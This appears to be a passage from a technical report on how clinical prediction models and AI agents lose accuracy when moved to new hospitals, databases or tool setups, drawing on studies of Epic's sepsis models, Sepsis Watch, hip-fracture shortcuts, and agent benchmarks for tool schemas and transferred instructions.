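A diagnosis code can arrive on time and in the right format but still mean something different at another hospital. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), by MGH CLAI, a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, covers dementia codes in hospital claims to Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, from more than 3,000 counties between 2016 and 2018. In every state, non-specific codes appeared in over 75% of dementia hospitalisations. Patients given a specific code, such as one for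 Alzheimer's disease, tended to get vaguer codes at later stays.

Coding also varied by place, and it matched the national pattern less closely in counties with more rural residents, more patients eligible for Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) or more Black or Hispanic dementia patients. The group's statistical model explained 38% of the variation in how closely local coding matched the national pattern.

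The group calls this loss of information diagnostic signal decay. A dementia code a specialist assigned after a brain scan and memory tests is better evidence than the same code from a rushed emergency visit. A model trained on the specialist's records may therefore rely too heavily on the code elsewhere. In the previous section's notation, P(Y | X) changes even though the official definition of the code doesn't. The claims show that coding differs, but not how often each code was wrong or how many extra errors a model would make as a result.

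As a remedy, the group proposes scoring the quality of each patient's record, using measures such as how specific and consistent the diagnoses are, and multiplying the model's predicted risk by 1 + α × (the patient's score − the reference score) / the reference score, where α sets the strength of the correction. The group sets α to 2.5 for dementia, which halves the predicted risk for a patient whose record scores 20% below the reference. In tests on synthetic records, this raised the F1 score for dementia by 34.9%. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are right. The method still needs testing on real records. It could also do harm by lowering the predicted risk for people in places with poor records, where doctors may already be missing dementia cases.

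### Shortcuts

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York (*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, 2019). On other X-rays from the same hospitals, it detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. They then asked whether it was recognising fractures or using a shortcut, a pattern that accompanies fractures at those hospitals but isn't part of the fracture itself. For example, patients who have had a fall may be more likely to get an urgent X-ray on a particular scanner. The images did contain such clues, since a model could identify the scanner from them with an AUROC of 1.00.

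To test for shortcuts, the team paired each of the 207 fracture images in the test set with a fracture-free image, choosing pairs that were increasingly alike in other ways.

| What the pairs had in common | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random pairs) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient variables and hospital variables, including scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

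In the last row, the model did no better than guessing. Some decline is normal when patients are more alike, but a model that recognised the fractures themselves should still have told most of the pairs apart. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, so a model could do well at Mount Sinai by using them as a shortcut. Much of that shortcut would disappear at a hospital that used one scanner for everybody, and nobody could tell from the images that anything was wrong.

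Models don't always rely on shortcuts. When Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar test on an Australian hip-fracture model, its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched pairs. Its developers had twice as many training images, a higher share of fractures and more careful labels. They had also cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at a higher resolution. However, the test was less strict because fewer variables were available for matching.

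### Agents in unfamiliar databases

Agents may cope better than a fixed model because they can read documentation and inspect a database before using it. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on eight published datasets of brain recordings from mice. Given the data, the original paper and its code, each agent made three attempts to convert each dataset to a common format.

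All 48 attempts produced a usable file, but only 11 passed every check. Two people rated 1,236 decisions, and one of them judged 13% to be wrong or concerning. The agents made mistakes such as leaving out the wrong recordings or guessing what a variable meant from its name, and few of the mistakes were crashes or coding errors. Results also varied between attempts, and about 5% of decisions matched the expert solution in some attempts but were plainly incorrect in others.

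An agent averaged the recordings over time intervals that were too long, which removed much of the brain activity, yet the converted data scored higher on a standard test than the expert version did. Standardised file formats brought no clear improvement, perhaps because each laboratory still decides what many of the fields mean.

*AgentEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on searching hospital records and predicting clinical decisions, such as a patient's diagnoses or procedures. The records came from MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-III, two databases from the same medical centre that differ in table structure and amount of detail. The table gives F1 scores for a basic agent running on Qwen3-30B, a small open model.

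| Task | MIMIC-IV, common conditions | MIMIC-IV, rare conditions | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| Laboratory tests | 0.130 | 0.076 | 0.142 |
| Microbiology | 0.127 | 0.055 | 0.187 |
| Prescriptions | 0.076 | 0.052 | 0.084 |
| Procedures | 0.247 | 0.265 | 0.012 |
| Transfers between units | 0.277 | 0.220 | 0.327 |
| Average | 0.159 | 0.126 | 0.132 |

The average fell by only about a sixth between the first and last columns, but the procedures score fell by 95% and four of the six tasks improved. The cases also differed, because the MIMIC-III set wasn't restricted to common conditions. But rare conditions hardly affected the procedures score within MIMIC-IV, which suggests that the database itself caused most of the drop. All of these scores are low, and stronger models would do better. Both databases come from the same hospital, so the study can't show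 what happens at a second one.

### The same tools, arranged differently

An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "set the thermostat". A schema describes each tool's name and inputs to the agent. Two companies can offer the same actions under very different schemas. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan et al., 2026) measured how much this matters by giving language models the same 2,748 tasks in simulated systems such as home appliances, cars and calendars. Nine open models were tested on 32 equivalent arrangements of the tools, and two commercial models on 13. Software translated every call back into the same underlying actions, so any difference in a model's success came from the arrangement.

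In the original version, an agent sets a thermostat with one call that gives the zone, mode and temperature. Liu and colleagues also made a version that merges all the heating functions into a single tool, where the agent has to name the operation it wants. Another version splits the thermostat tool into separate tools for heating, cooling and other modes. In a "transaction" version, the agent needs five calls to open a request, enter the three values one at a time and confirm.

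Success rates ranged from 0 to 97% depending on how the tools were arranged. Merging each domain's tools into one lowered success by a median of 19 percentage points across the open models, while splitting them did little harm. Changing descriptions or the order of inputs also mattered little for most models. Transactions reduced many older models' success rates to near zero. The success rates of the two commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, also varied by 32 points each between arrangements. Few companies would put every function into one tool, so the differences between real sites are probably smaller than the full range.

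The arrangement also affected what kind of mistake the agents made. With merged tools, most of their mistakes were calls that the software rejected, which a monitoring system can count. When they had to look up a tool's inputs before using it, they more often made valid calls with the wrong values, which a log would show as successful.

### Instructions written somewhere else

Many organisations give their agents written instructions based on past failures, and may want to reuse those instructions at the next site. In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) had a strong model write such instructions from an agent's earlier runs, then tried them unchanged in other settings.

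In a text-based game of household chores, the instructions raised other models' success rates by up to 23.6 points, but the effect depended on how the models chose their words. One set of instructions raised a small model's success rate by 6.9 points when it always picked the most likely next word, but lowered it by 16 points when its choices were slightly random.

The results were weaker in simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. Of 135 combinations of instructions, model and industry, only one had a clear effect after correction for the number of comparisons, a gain of 9.7 points. Many of the others may have had effects too small for the study to confirm. Instructions did 1.7 points better on average in the industry they came from. In one airline task that Lin and colleagues chose as an illustration, instructions from telecoms led the agent to issue an unnecessary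 certificate, and the success rate fell from 62% to 12%.

Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also mattered. Lin and colleagues took instructions for web research from runs limited to about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and applied them in runs with a 128,000-token limit. With the instructions, Qwen3-32B averaged 24.7 tool calls per question, compared with 10.4 without them, and it repeated an identical search in 39% of runs instead of 17%. Its accuracy on the first attempt didn't fall, so a site that tracked only this accuracy would have had no sign of the problem other than a higher bill.

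### How small losses per step add up

Many of these differences make some steps slightly less reliable without stopping the agent. By the formula from the first section, an agent that is 99.5% reliable at each step fails 4.9% of ten-step tasks, while one that is 98% reliable fails 18.3%. The second agent fails almost four times as many tasks, but a site that checked 50 steps would struggle to tell the two apart.

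Pipeline faults often violate the formula's assumption of independent steps, because a single fault can affect many steps of the same task. In the extreme case, every step fails in 2% of tasks and no step fails in the rest. The failure rate per step is then 2%, but only 2% of tasks fail, instead of the 18% the formula predicts. At the other extreme, errors are fully independent. Each attempt in the mouse recordings involved about 26 rated decisions, and if 13% had been wrong independently, only about 3% of attempts would have been free of mistakes.

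The formula also leaves out mistakes that the agent corrects. If an agent makes a mistake in 2% of steps but notices and fixes three quarters of them, the effective rate is 0.5% per step, or about 5% per task. Agents may not be that good at finding mistakes. When Zhang and Branson asked two separate agents to judge the converted datasets without an expert solution, one caught 28% of the mistakes and the other 56%. Both also flagged roughly two or more acceptable decisions for every real mistake.

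An agent can correct its mistakes much more easily when the software returns an error. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2% of steps at each of two sites, and every task takes ten steps. The first site's software rejects three quarters of the bad calls, and the agent fixes all of these, so about 5% of tasks fail. The second site's software rejects only a quarter of them, so about 14% of tasks fail, even if the agent fixes every rejected call.

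The tool experiments are consistent with this. In Liu and colleagues' main test, the agent received an error message after an invalid call and could retry. The newest open models lost less than 7 points when each domain's tools were merged. In a separate test on four established benchmarks, the software dropped invalid calls without an error message. One of the same models lost between 26 and 67 points on three of those benchmarks under the most difficult arrangements. The tasks and some of the arrangements differed between the tests, so the lack of retries probably explains only part of the gap.

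### Which repairs carried over

Liu and colleagues tried several fixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The table shows its success rate with a one-sentence instruction on how to use the tools, and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on either the original arrangement or a mix of seven.

| Arrangement | No repair | One-sentence instruction | Trained on original only | Trained on seven |
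|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | – | 82% | 81% |
| All tools merged | 36% | 64% | 47% | 79% |
| Transaction | 28% | 34% | 30% | 62% |
| Look up inputs first | 7% | 52% | 13% | 75% |

In two cases, a single sentence fixed a large part of the problem with almost no downside. Training fixed more, but only for the kinds of change the model had practised, including new combinations of them. On the four established benchmarks, the gains from training shrank to 3 points for arrangements in the training mix and 0.3 points for others. Practice with the original tools helped little on the difficult arrangements, so a long record at one site is weak evidence that an agent can handle another site's interface.

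Other fixes have had similarly mixed results. Liao and colleagues developed an agent that rereads its whole search history and draws on a memory of lessons from earlier cases. It beat the basic agent's average F1 score by 33% on common conditions in MIMIC-IV and by 17% in MIMIC-III. The memory alone added 0.016 to the F1 score in MIMIC-IV but only 0.004 in MIMIC-III. Zhang and Branson found that newer models and a revised prompt raised the average quality of the conversions, to 91% in the best combination, though some attempts still contained errors. They had revised the prompt after seeing how agents failed on these eight datasets, so it may help less on others.

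Imported instructions can work slightly better than ones written locally. For one mid-sized model in the customer-service tests, Lin and colleagues compared instructions based on its own failures with instructions based on those of a smaller and a larger model in the same industry. The local version raised success from 21% to 33% for airlines, from 55% to 63% for shops and from 56% to 58% for telecoms. In each industry, one of the imported versions did slightly better, but which one varied, so the site would have had to test them to know which to use.

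Tests of that kind can be fairly small if they use the site's own tasks. Liu and colleagues tried to predict which tool arrangements would be difficult for a model. Simple trial commands generated from the tool descriptions gave a rank correlation with the full results of at most 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match. About 100 real tasks per arrangement gave 0.81, and even 36 gave 0.72.

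## What happened when deployed prediction models moved to new sites

Prediction models have a longer record of use at new sites than agents do, and researchers have studied some of them in hundreds of thousands of patients. Most of these models take in a patient's data and return a score, without using tools or carrying out a series of steps. The best-documented example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals.

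### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic released a model that scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

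*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. These figures imply that it misclassified about 20% of stays. A model that never raised an alert would have misclassified only the 6.6% of stays with sepsis, so the overall error rate is a poor measure of such a model.

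Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each identified sepsis and dated its onset. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from clinicians already suspecting it.

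Timing made an even larger difference in Houston, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments. The model flagged 41% of sepsis cases if any alert during the visit counted, and 31% of its alerts were right. If sepsis had to follow within six hours of the alert, those figures fell to 15% and 8%. About half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun. The model did better in Houston than in Michigan by the first count, but much worse by the second.

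*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals, using the same method for all of them and more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The team suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. The three characteristics probably tend to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to show which of them matters most.

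### A second version, tuned to each hospital

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each system had tuned its own copy of the model. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition at every site, which requires signs of organ damage along with a suspected infection. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each one's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of its sepsis cases. The last row of the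 table is calculated from the published figures.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| All encounters misjudged | 18% | 14% | 7% | 5% |

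The model caught the same share of sepsis cases at every site, but its overall error rate was almost four times as high at Michigan as at MetroHealth. AUROC was a poor guide to how often an alert was correct. OHSU had the second-lowest AUROC but the highest share of correct alerts, because sepsis was more common there.

The sites also differed in how early correct alerts came. The median warning time before sepsis ranged from 1.9 hours at Emory to 10.3 hours at OHSU, a difference not captured by any of the error measures in the table.

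Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% at OHSU. Michigan and OHSU, where the model did worse, were also large specialist centres with sicker patients, which fits the pattern from the nine hospitals.

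Length of stay probably explains some of the difference too. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, so the model had many more chances to raise a false alarm about each Michigan patient. When the researchers judged each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours, specificity was 96% at both sites. The model still found a smaller share of cases at Michigan (25%) than at MetroHealth (37%) by this measure, so longer stays don't explain the whole difference.

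Laboratory routines also affected the results. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught from 60% at both sites to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

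The first version was still running silently at all four sites, so the researchers could compare it with the new version on the same patients. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of its alerts were right. The new version was better at every site, and the gap between the best and worst AUROC shrank from 0.19 to 0.10. The study can't show how much of this came from local tuning, since no site ran an untuned copy of the new version.

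These results may slightly overstate the model's performance. Clinicians could see the alerts, and Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore help turn a false alarm into a recorded case of sepsis. The effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version went live and staff were already used to alerts from the old one.

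### Why a hospital can't copy another's threshold

The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Michigan would have had fewer false alarms with Emory's threshold but caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while Emory would have caught more cases with Michigan's threshold but had more false alarms. Either hospital could have made this mistake even if the model's AUROC looked good locally.

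The scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 37 doesn't mean a 37% risk. Tuning also changes how the model turns a patient's data into a score, so quite different patients can get the same score at different sites.

Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a hospital's initial evaluation. At that threshold, the model would have caught more than 60% of sepsis cases at three of the four health systems, but fewer at Michigan. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy of the model at the same threshold at three hospitals around Boston. The model caught 62% of cases, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

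Even at a fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate depended heavily on patients' ages. Among patients without sepsis, the Boston model flagged fewer than 1% of those under 34, 9% of those aged 34 to 69, and 32% of those over 69. The overall rate was 12%, and about a quarter of patients were over 69. With the same rate in each age group, a hospital where 50% of patients were over 69, 35% were 34 to 69, and 15% were under 34 would have a false-alarm rate of about 19%.

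A hospital can find its own threshold by running the model silently. It records each sepsis patient's highest score before onset, then sets the threshold at the value that 60% of those patients reached. With 100 such patients, the true share caught would probably be within ten percentage points of the target. MetroHealth, which saw roughly 270 patients a day, would have 100 sepsis cases in about three weeks, but a small hospital might need many months.

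### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Some of the variation between published results comes from how studies define sepsis, not from differences between sites. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran a single tuned copy of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area, and judged the same scores for 198,494 encounters by three definitions. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, hospitals use SEP-1 to report the quality of their care to the US government, and public health agencies use the Adult Sepsis Event to track how common sepsis is.

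| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Changing the definition moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 difference between the best and worst AUROCs at the four health systems. Two hospitals that used different definitions could easily mistake the resulting gap for a difference between their patients or records.

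The definition with the highest AUROC did not produce the most reliable alerts. Dutta and colleagues found that at any given score, an alert was more likely to be right under Sepsis-3 than under SEP-1. Sepsis-3 covers more than twice as many cases as SEP-1, and the hospitals had trained the model on it.

The model's accuracy varied more between departments than between types of hospital. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.88 at academic centres, 0.90 at community hospitals and 0.89 at the smallest rural ones. When the researchers judged individual scores by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Extending the model from the emergency department to intensive care could therefore reduce its accuracy more than moving it to another hospital's emergency department.

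The unit of analysis can matter even more. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.86 when each patient counted once and 0.62 when each hour's score counted separately. Counting by patient usually means taking the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. This leaves out earlier false alarms for patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home quickly (after a median of 4.7 hours in this study), which leaves little time for false alarms.

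The hourly method compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay, so the model's score doesn't benefit from sepsis being more common soon after arrival. But the method is closer to what staff experience. About 4% of the hourly alerts were correct. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When the researchers simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms were silencing later, correct ones.

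### A model that kept its accuracy

Duke University's hospitals have used their own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, since 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025), Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.83 to 0.94 in tests at Duke, so performance did not clearly drop at the new sites.

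The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also gives results at fixed thresholds. These are for a threshold of 0.6 on the model's scale from 0 to 1:

| | Akron City | Barberton | Green | Wadsworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 3.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| AUROC | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.928 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 84% | 82% | 91% | 86% |
| Alerts that were right | 20% | 19% | 13% | 18% |

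A threshold could be copied between these four departments with only moderate consequences. All four ran the same model, without the separate tuning that made Epic's scores hard to compare. The share of correct alerts still varied. It was lowest at Green because few patients there had sepsis, even though Green had the highest AUROC.

The result is encouraging, but the test favored Sepsis Watch in some ways. It covered only the first 36 hours of visits that began in emergency departments, where Epic's model also does best. The definition of sepsis came from earlier work by the Duke team, so the reference standard suited the model. Many of Valan and colleagues also worked at Duke, and the data were historical. The four departments belong to one health system and probably share many routines, so the study is closer to evidence of one successful move than of four.

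Other sepsis models have lost more performance. Valan and colleagues cite a deep-learning model by Moor and colleagues whose AUROC was 0.84 on data like those used to develop it and 0.76 elsewhere. Retraining it on a small amount of local data recovered only part of the loss.

### How much accuracy models usually lose

A single model tends to attract attention when it fails badly or holds up unusually well, so larger samples of models give a better idea of what normally happens.

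Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, tested 104 published models on patients from clinical trials, a total of 158 tests. The models predicted events such as heart attacks, or deaths among people with heart failure. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the original studies and 0.64 in the new patients. Since guessing already gives 0.5, the researchers measured the loss as a share of the distance above it:

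loss = (original AUROC − new AUROC) / (original AUROC − 0.5).

A fall from 0.76 to 0.64 is a loss of 46%, and the median over the individual tests was 49%.

Clinical trials recruit fairly similar patients, which by itself lowers the AUROC, so the researchers calculated the AUROC that each model would have had in the new patients if all its predicted risks had been correct. The median was 0.68. The drop from 0.76 to 0.68 reflects the narrower case mix, and the further drop to 0.64 reflects faults in the models. These medians suggest that case mix caused two thirds of the total drop, but they come from slightly different sets of tests, and Gulati and colleagues put the share at about half.

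Models lost less when the new patients resembled the old ones. Clinical experts compared the two groups of patients in each test, looking at who was eligible, where they had been recruited and how ill they were. The median loss was 30% when the experts found no clinically relevant difference and 55% when they found at least one. An adopter can make the same comparison before launch, although the differences were often subtle and took experts to identify.

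The sample isn't typical of deployed models. Many of the trials were old, and hospital patients are more varied than trial participants, so the loss in ordinary practice may be smaller. But the researchers could test only 15% of their 674 candidate models, mostly because the trials had not recorded the inputs that the others needed. A hospital that lacks those inputs couldn't run those models either.

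A second review suggests that how much accuracy a model loses at a new site depends on how carefully its developers originally measured that accuracy. Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, collected 245 external validations of 18 models that predict recovery or death after a serious brain injury. They graded each development study with a standard checklist for risk of bias, which covers faults such as too few patients, poor handling of missing data and inadequate testing before publication.

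| Risk of bias in development | Tests | Median AUROC in development | Median AUROC elsewhere | Middle half of results elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 139 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76–0.84 |
| Unclear | 61 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.77–0.88 |
| High | 45 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.69–0.84 |

The well-developed models lost no AUROC on average, while the poorly developed ones lost a median of 18% of the amount by which their AUROC exceeded 0.5. But the two groups had almost the same median AUROC in new patients. The poorly developed models lost more mainly because their original AUROCs were too high, as often happens when a model fits the quirks of a small sample. An adopter who chose by published AUROC would have preferred the poorly developed models and then got worse performance than expected.

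The low-risk group contains only four models, and 127 of its 139 tests involved a single family of models, IMPACT. The good result may be partly because a few inputs predict the outcome of brain injury about equally well everywhere. Case mix mattered here too. Compared with models that moved between similar kinds of study, models that moved from ordinary patients to a clinical trial lost considerably more performance, while those that moved from a trial to ordinary patients lost almost no more.

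### Calibration often fails, but is easier to repair

A model that ranks patients well at a new site can still give them the wrong probabilities. In the cardiovascular tests, predictions were off by a median of about half the local event rate. If 10% of patients had a heart attack, the typical prediction would be wrong by about 5 percentage points.

The error in predicted probabilities was just as large when the old and new patients were alike. Similarity between sites therefore gave some protection against a loss of ranking ability but little against wrong probabilities, which a different event rate alone can cause.

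The brain-injury models overestimated risk in some settings and underestimated it in others. Researchers often measure this error with the calibration intercept, which is 0 when predictions are right on average, negative when they are too high and positive when they are too low. For deaths, the intercept ranged from −1.27 to 0.93 across the published tests. Patients with a predicted 30% risk of death would have had an actual risk of about 11% at the lowest intercept and 52% at the highest.

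The standard repair leaves the model's inputs and their relative weights alone and adjusts only the predicted probability *p*:

log(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *a* + *b* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The site estimates *a* and *b* from its own patients. Changing *a* raises or lowers all the predictions. A value of *b* below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. Most of the cardiovascular models needed this, since their median slope was 0.64. With *b* = 0.64 and *a* = 0, a predicted risk of 5% becomes 13%, and one of 80% becomes 71%.

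Adjusting *a* alone reduced the cardiovascular models' calibration error by a median of 56%, and adjusting both *a* and *b* reduced it by 93%. Re-estimating every weight in the model improved calibration almost no further. Adjusting *a* and *b* doesn't change how the model ranks patients (as long as *b* is positive), so it can't restore lost AUROC. It also requires local patients whose outcomes are known, and Gulati and colleagues note that many clinics can't recalibrate their models.

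Whether bad calibration does harm depends on the level of risk at which clinicians choose to treat. Gulati and colleagues called a model harmful if using it would lead to worse decisions than treating everybody or treating nobody. When the treatment threshold equalled the average risk in the new patients, 8% of unadjusted models were harmful. The share was 55% when the threshold was half the average risk and 44% when it was twice the average. Near the average, even a rough estimate can help with a close decision, but a clinic that wants to withhold a useful treatment from only the safest patients needs much more accurate probabilities.

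Recalibration reduced these harms but did not remove them. Of the original models, 91% were harmful at some threshold between half and twice the average risk. The share fell to 53% after both adjustments and to 48% after re-estimating every weight. This test is demanding because a model fails if it is harmful at even one threshold, including thresholds no clinic would use.

### The average hides most of the variation

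The results can be compared roughly by AUROC, although the definitions and methods differ.

| Models | AUROC reported by developers | AUROC at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63–0.84 |
| Epic, version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sepsis Watch | 0.83–0.94 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Cardiovascular (median) | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Brain injury, low risk of bias (median) | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Brain injury, high risk of bias (median) | 0.86 | 0.79 |

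The first row covers only the Michigan study and the four health systems. Tuttle and colleagues report a wider range across published tests of Epic's first version, from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

For Epic's second version, the average AUROC over the four health systems was 0.87, slightly higher than the company's own figures. The average change therefore shows no loss, even though the model misjudged 18% of encounters at one site and 5% at another. The well-developed brain-injury models also gained 0.02 on average, but the middle half of their results spanned 0.08. The cardiovascular models, by contrast, had a median AUROC drop of 0.12, and the middle half of their new results spanned only 0.07, so most of them clearly did worse on the new patients.

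A hospital choosing a model therefore takes two risks. The published figure may be too optimistic for every site, which a careful reading of the development study can partly reveal. The hospital may also be an unusually difficult place for the model, as Michigan was for both of Epic's versions. Averaging over more sites gives a better estimate of the typical loss in performance, but it doesn't reduce the variation between hospitals. A prediction interval, the range likely to contain the result at one new site, has to include that variation.

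Fewer comparable measurements exist outside health care. The employment and health-insurance models described earlier lost 9 and 18 percentage points of accuracy when moved between US states, but researchers used them to study distribution shift, so neither figure is a good estimate of the loss a business should expect from a deployed system.

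## What happened when AI agents moved to new settings

Studies that follow one unchanged agent across several organisations appear to be very rare. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research on how well agents cope with unfamiliar tasks and surroundings, and found no established benchmark for comparing them. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lists eight related benchmarks for agents, seven of them biomedical. Only one of the eight tested results on a different place, period or group of patients.

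Even the more realistic tests tend to use data from a single site. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between doctors, such as investigating an abnormal test result and ordering the follow-up. The tasks took an average of 27 tool calls. The best of 12 models completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt but only 28% on all three attempts. All the patient records came from Stanford's health system, so the results can't show how the failure rate would change elsewhere. Because success varied between attempts, a fair comparison of two sites would also need repeated runs at each.

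The closest available evidence comes from studies of two clinical agents, tests of coding agents on private software, and tests of agents that build prediction models. In nearly all of them, something else changed along with the site.

### Two clinical agents

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs. Clinicians often record signs of this only in free-text notes. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches each note for six of these side effects, including inflammation of the lungs, liver and heart muscle. For each one, it reports whether the patient has it now or had it before, how severe it is, whether the clinician blamed the drug, and how certain the clinician was.

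The agent detected current side effects with an F1 score of 0.92 on 263 older notes. The team then ran it silently on 884 new notes at the same Boston health system from May to July 2025. Its F1 score on the new notes was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

These figures aren't fully comparable, because the 0.92 covers detection alone and the later scores also cover the labels for cause and certainty. But all three kinds of label had scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on the older notes, so combining them can't explain much of the fall. The score for cause alone fell from at least 0.92 to 0.77. The exact size of the drop is less certain, because the two phases may have averaged their scores differently.

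The model, prompts and health system stayed the same, but the new notes came from different templates and covered a wider range of patients, symptoms and writing styles. A research assistant reviewed most of the new notes alone, so the reference standard also changed. That probably explains little of the drop, because the assistant had agreed closely with an oncologist on the first 102 notes.

The results for lung inflammation suggest that the prompts also fitted the older notes too closely. The team had refined its prompts only on notes from patients with this condition. Lung inflammation tied for the highest detection score on the older notes, at 0.96, but had the lowest combined score of the six conditions in silent running, at 0.71. Six conditions are too few to confirm this explanation.

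The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per note or per grade. The agent's severity grades matched the reviewer's in 62% of the new notes. Each note has 12 grades, because each condition is graded once for the present and once for the past. If a match required all 12 grades to be right and errors were independent, an error rate of 38% per note would be only about 4% per grade.

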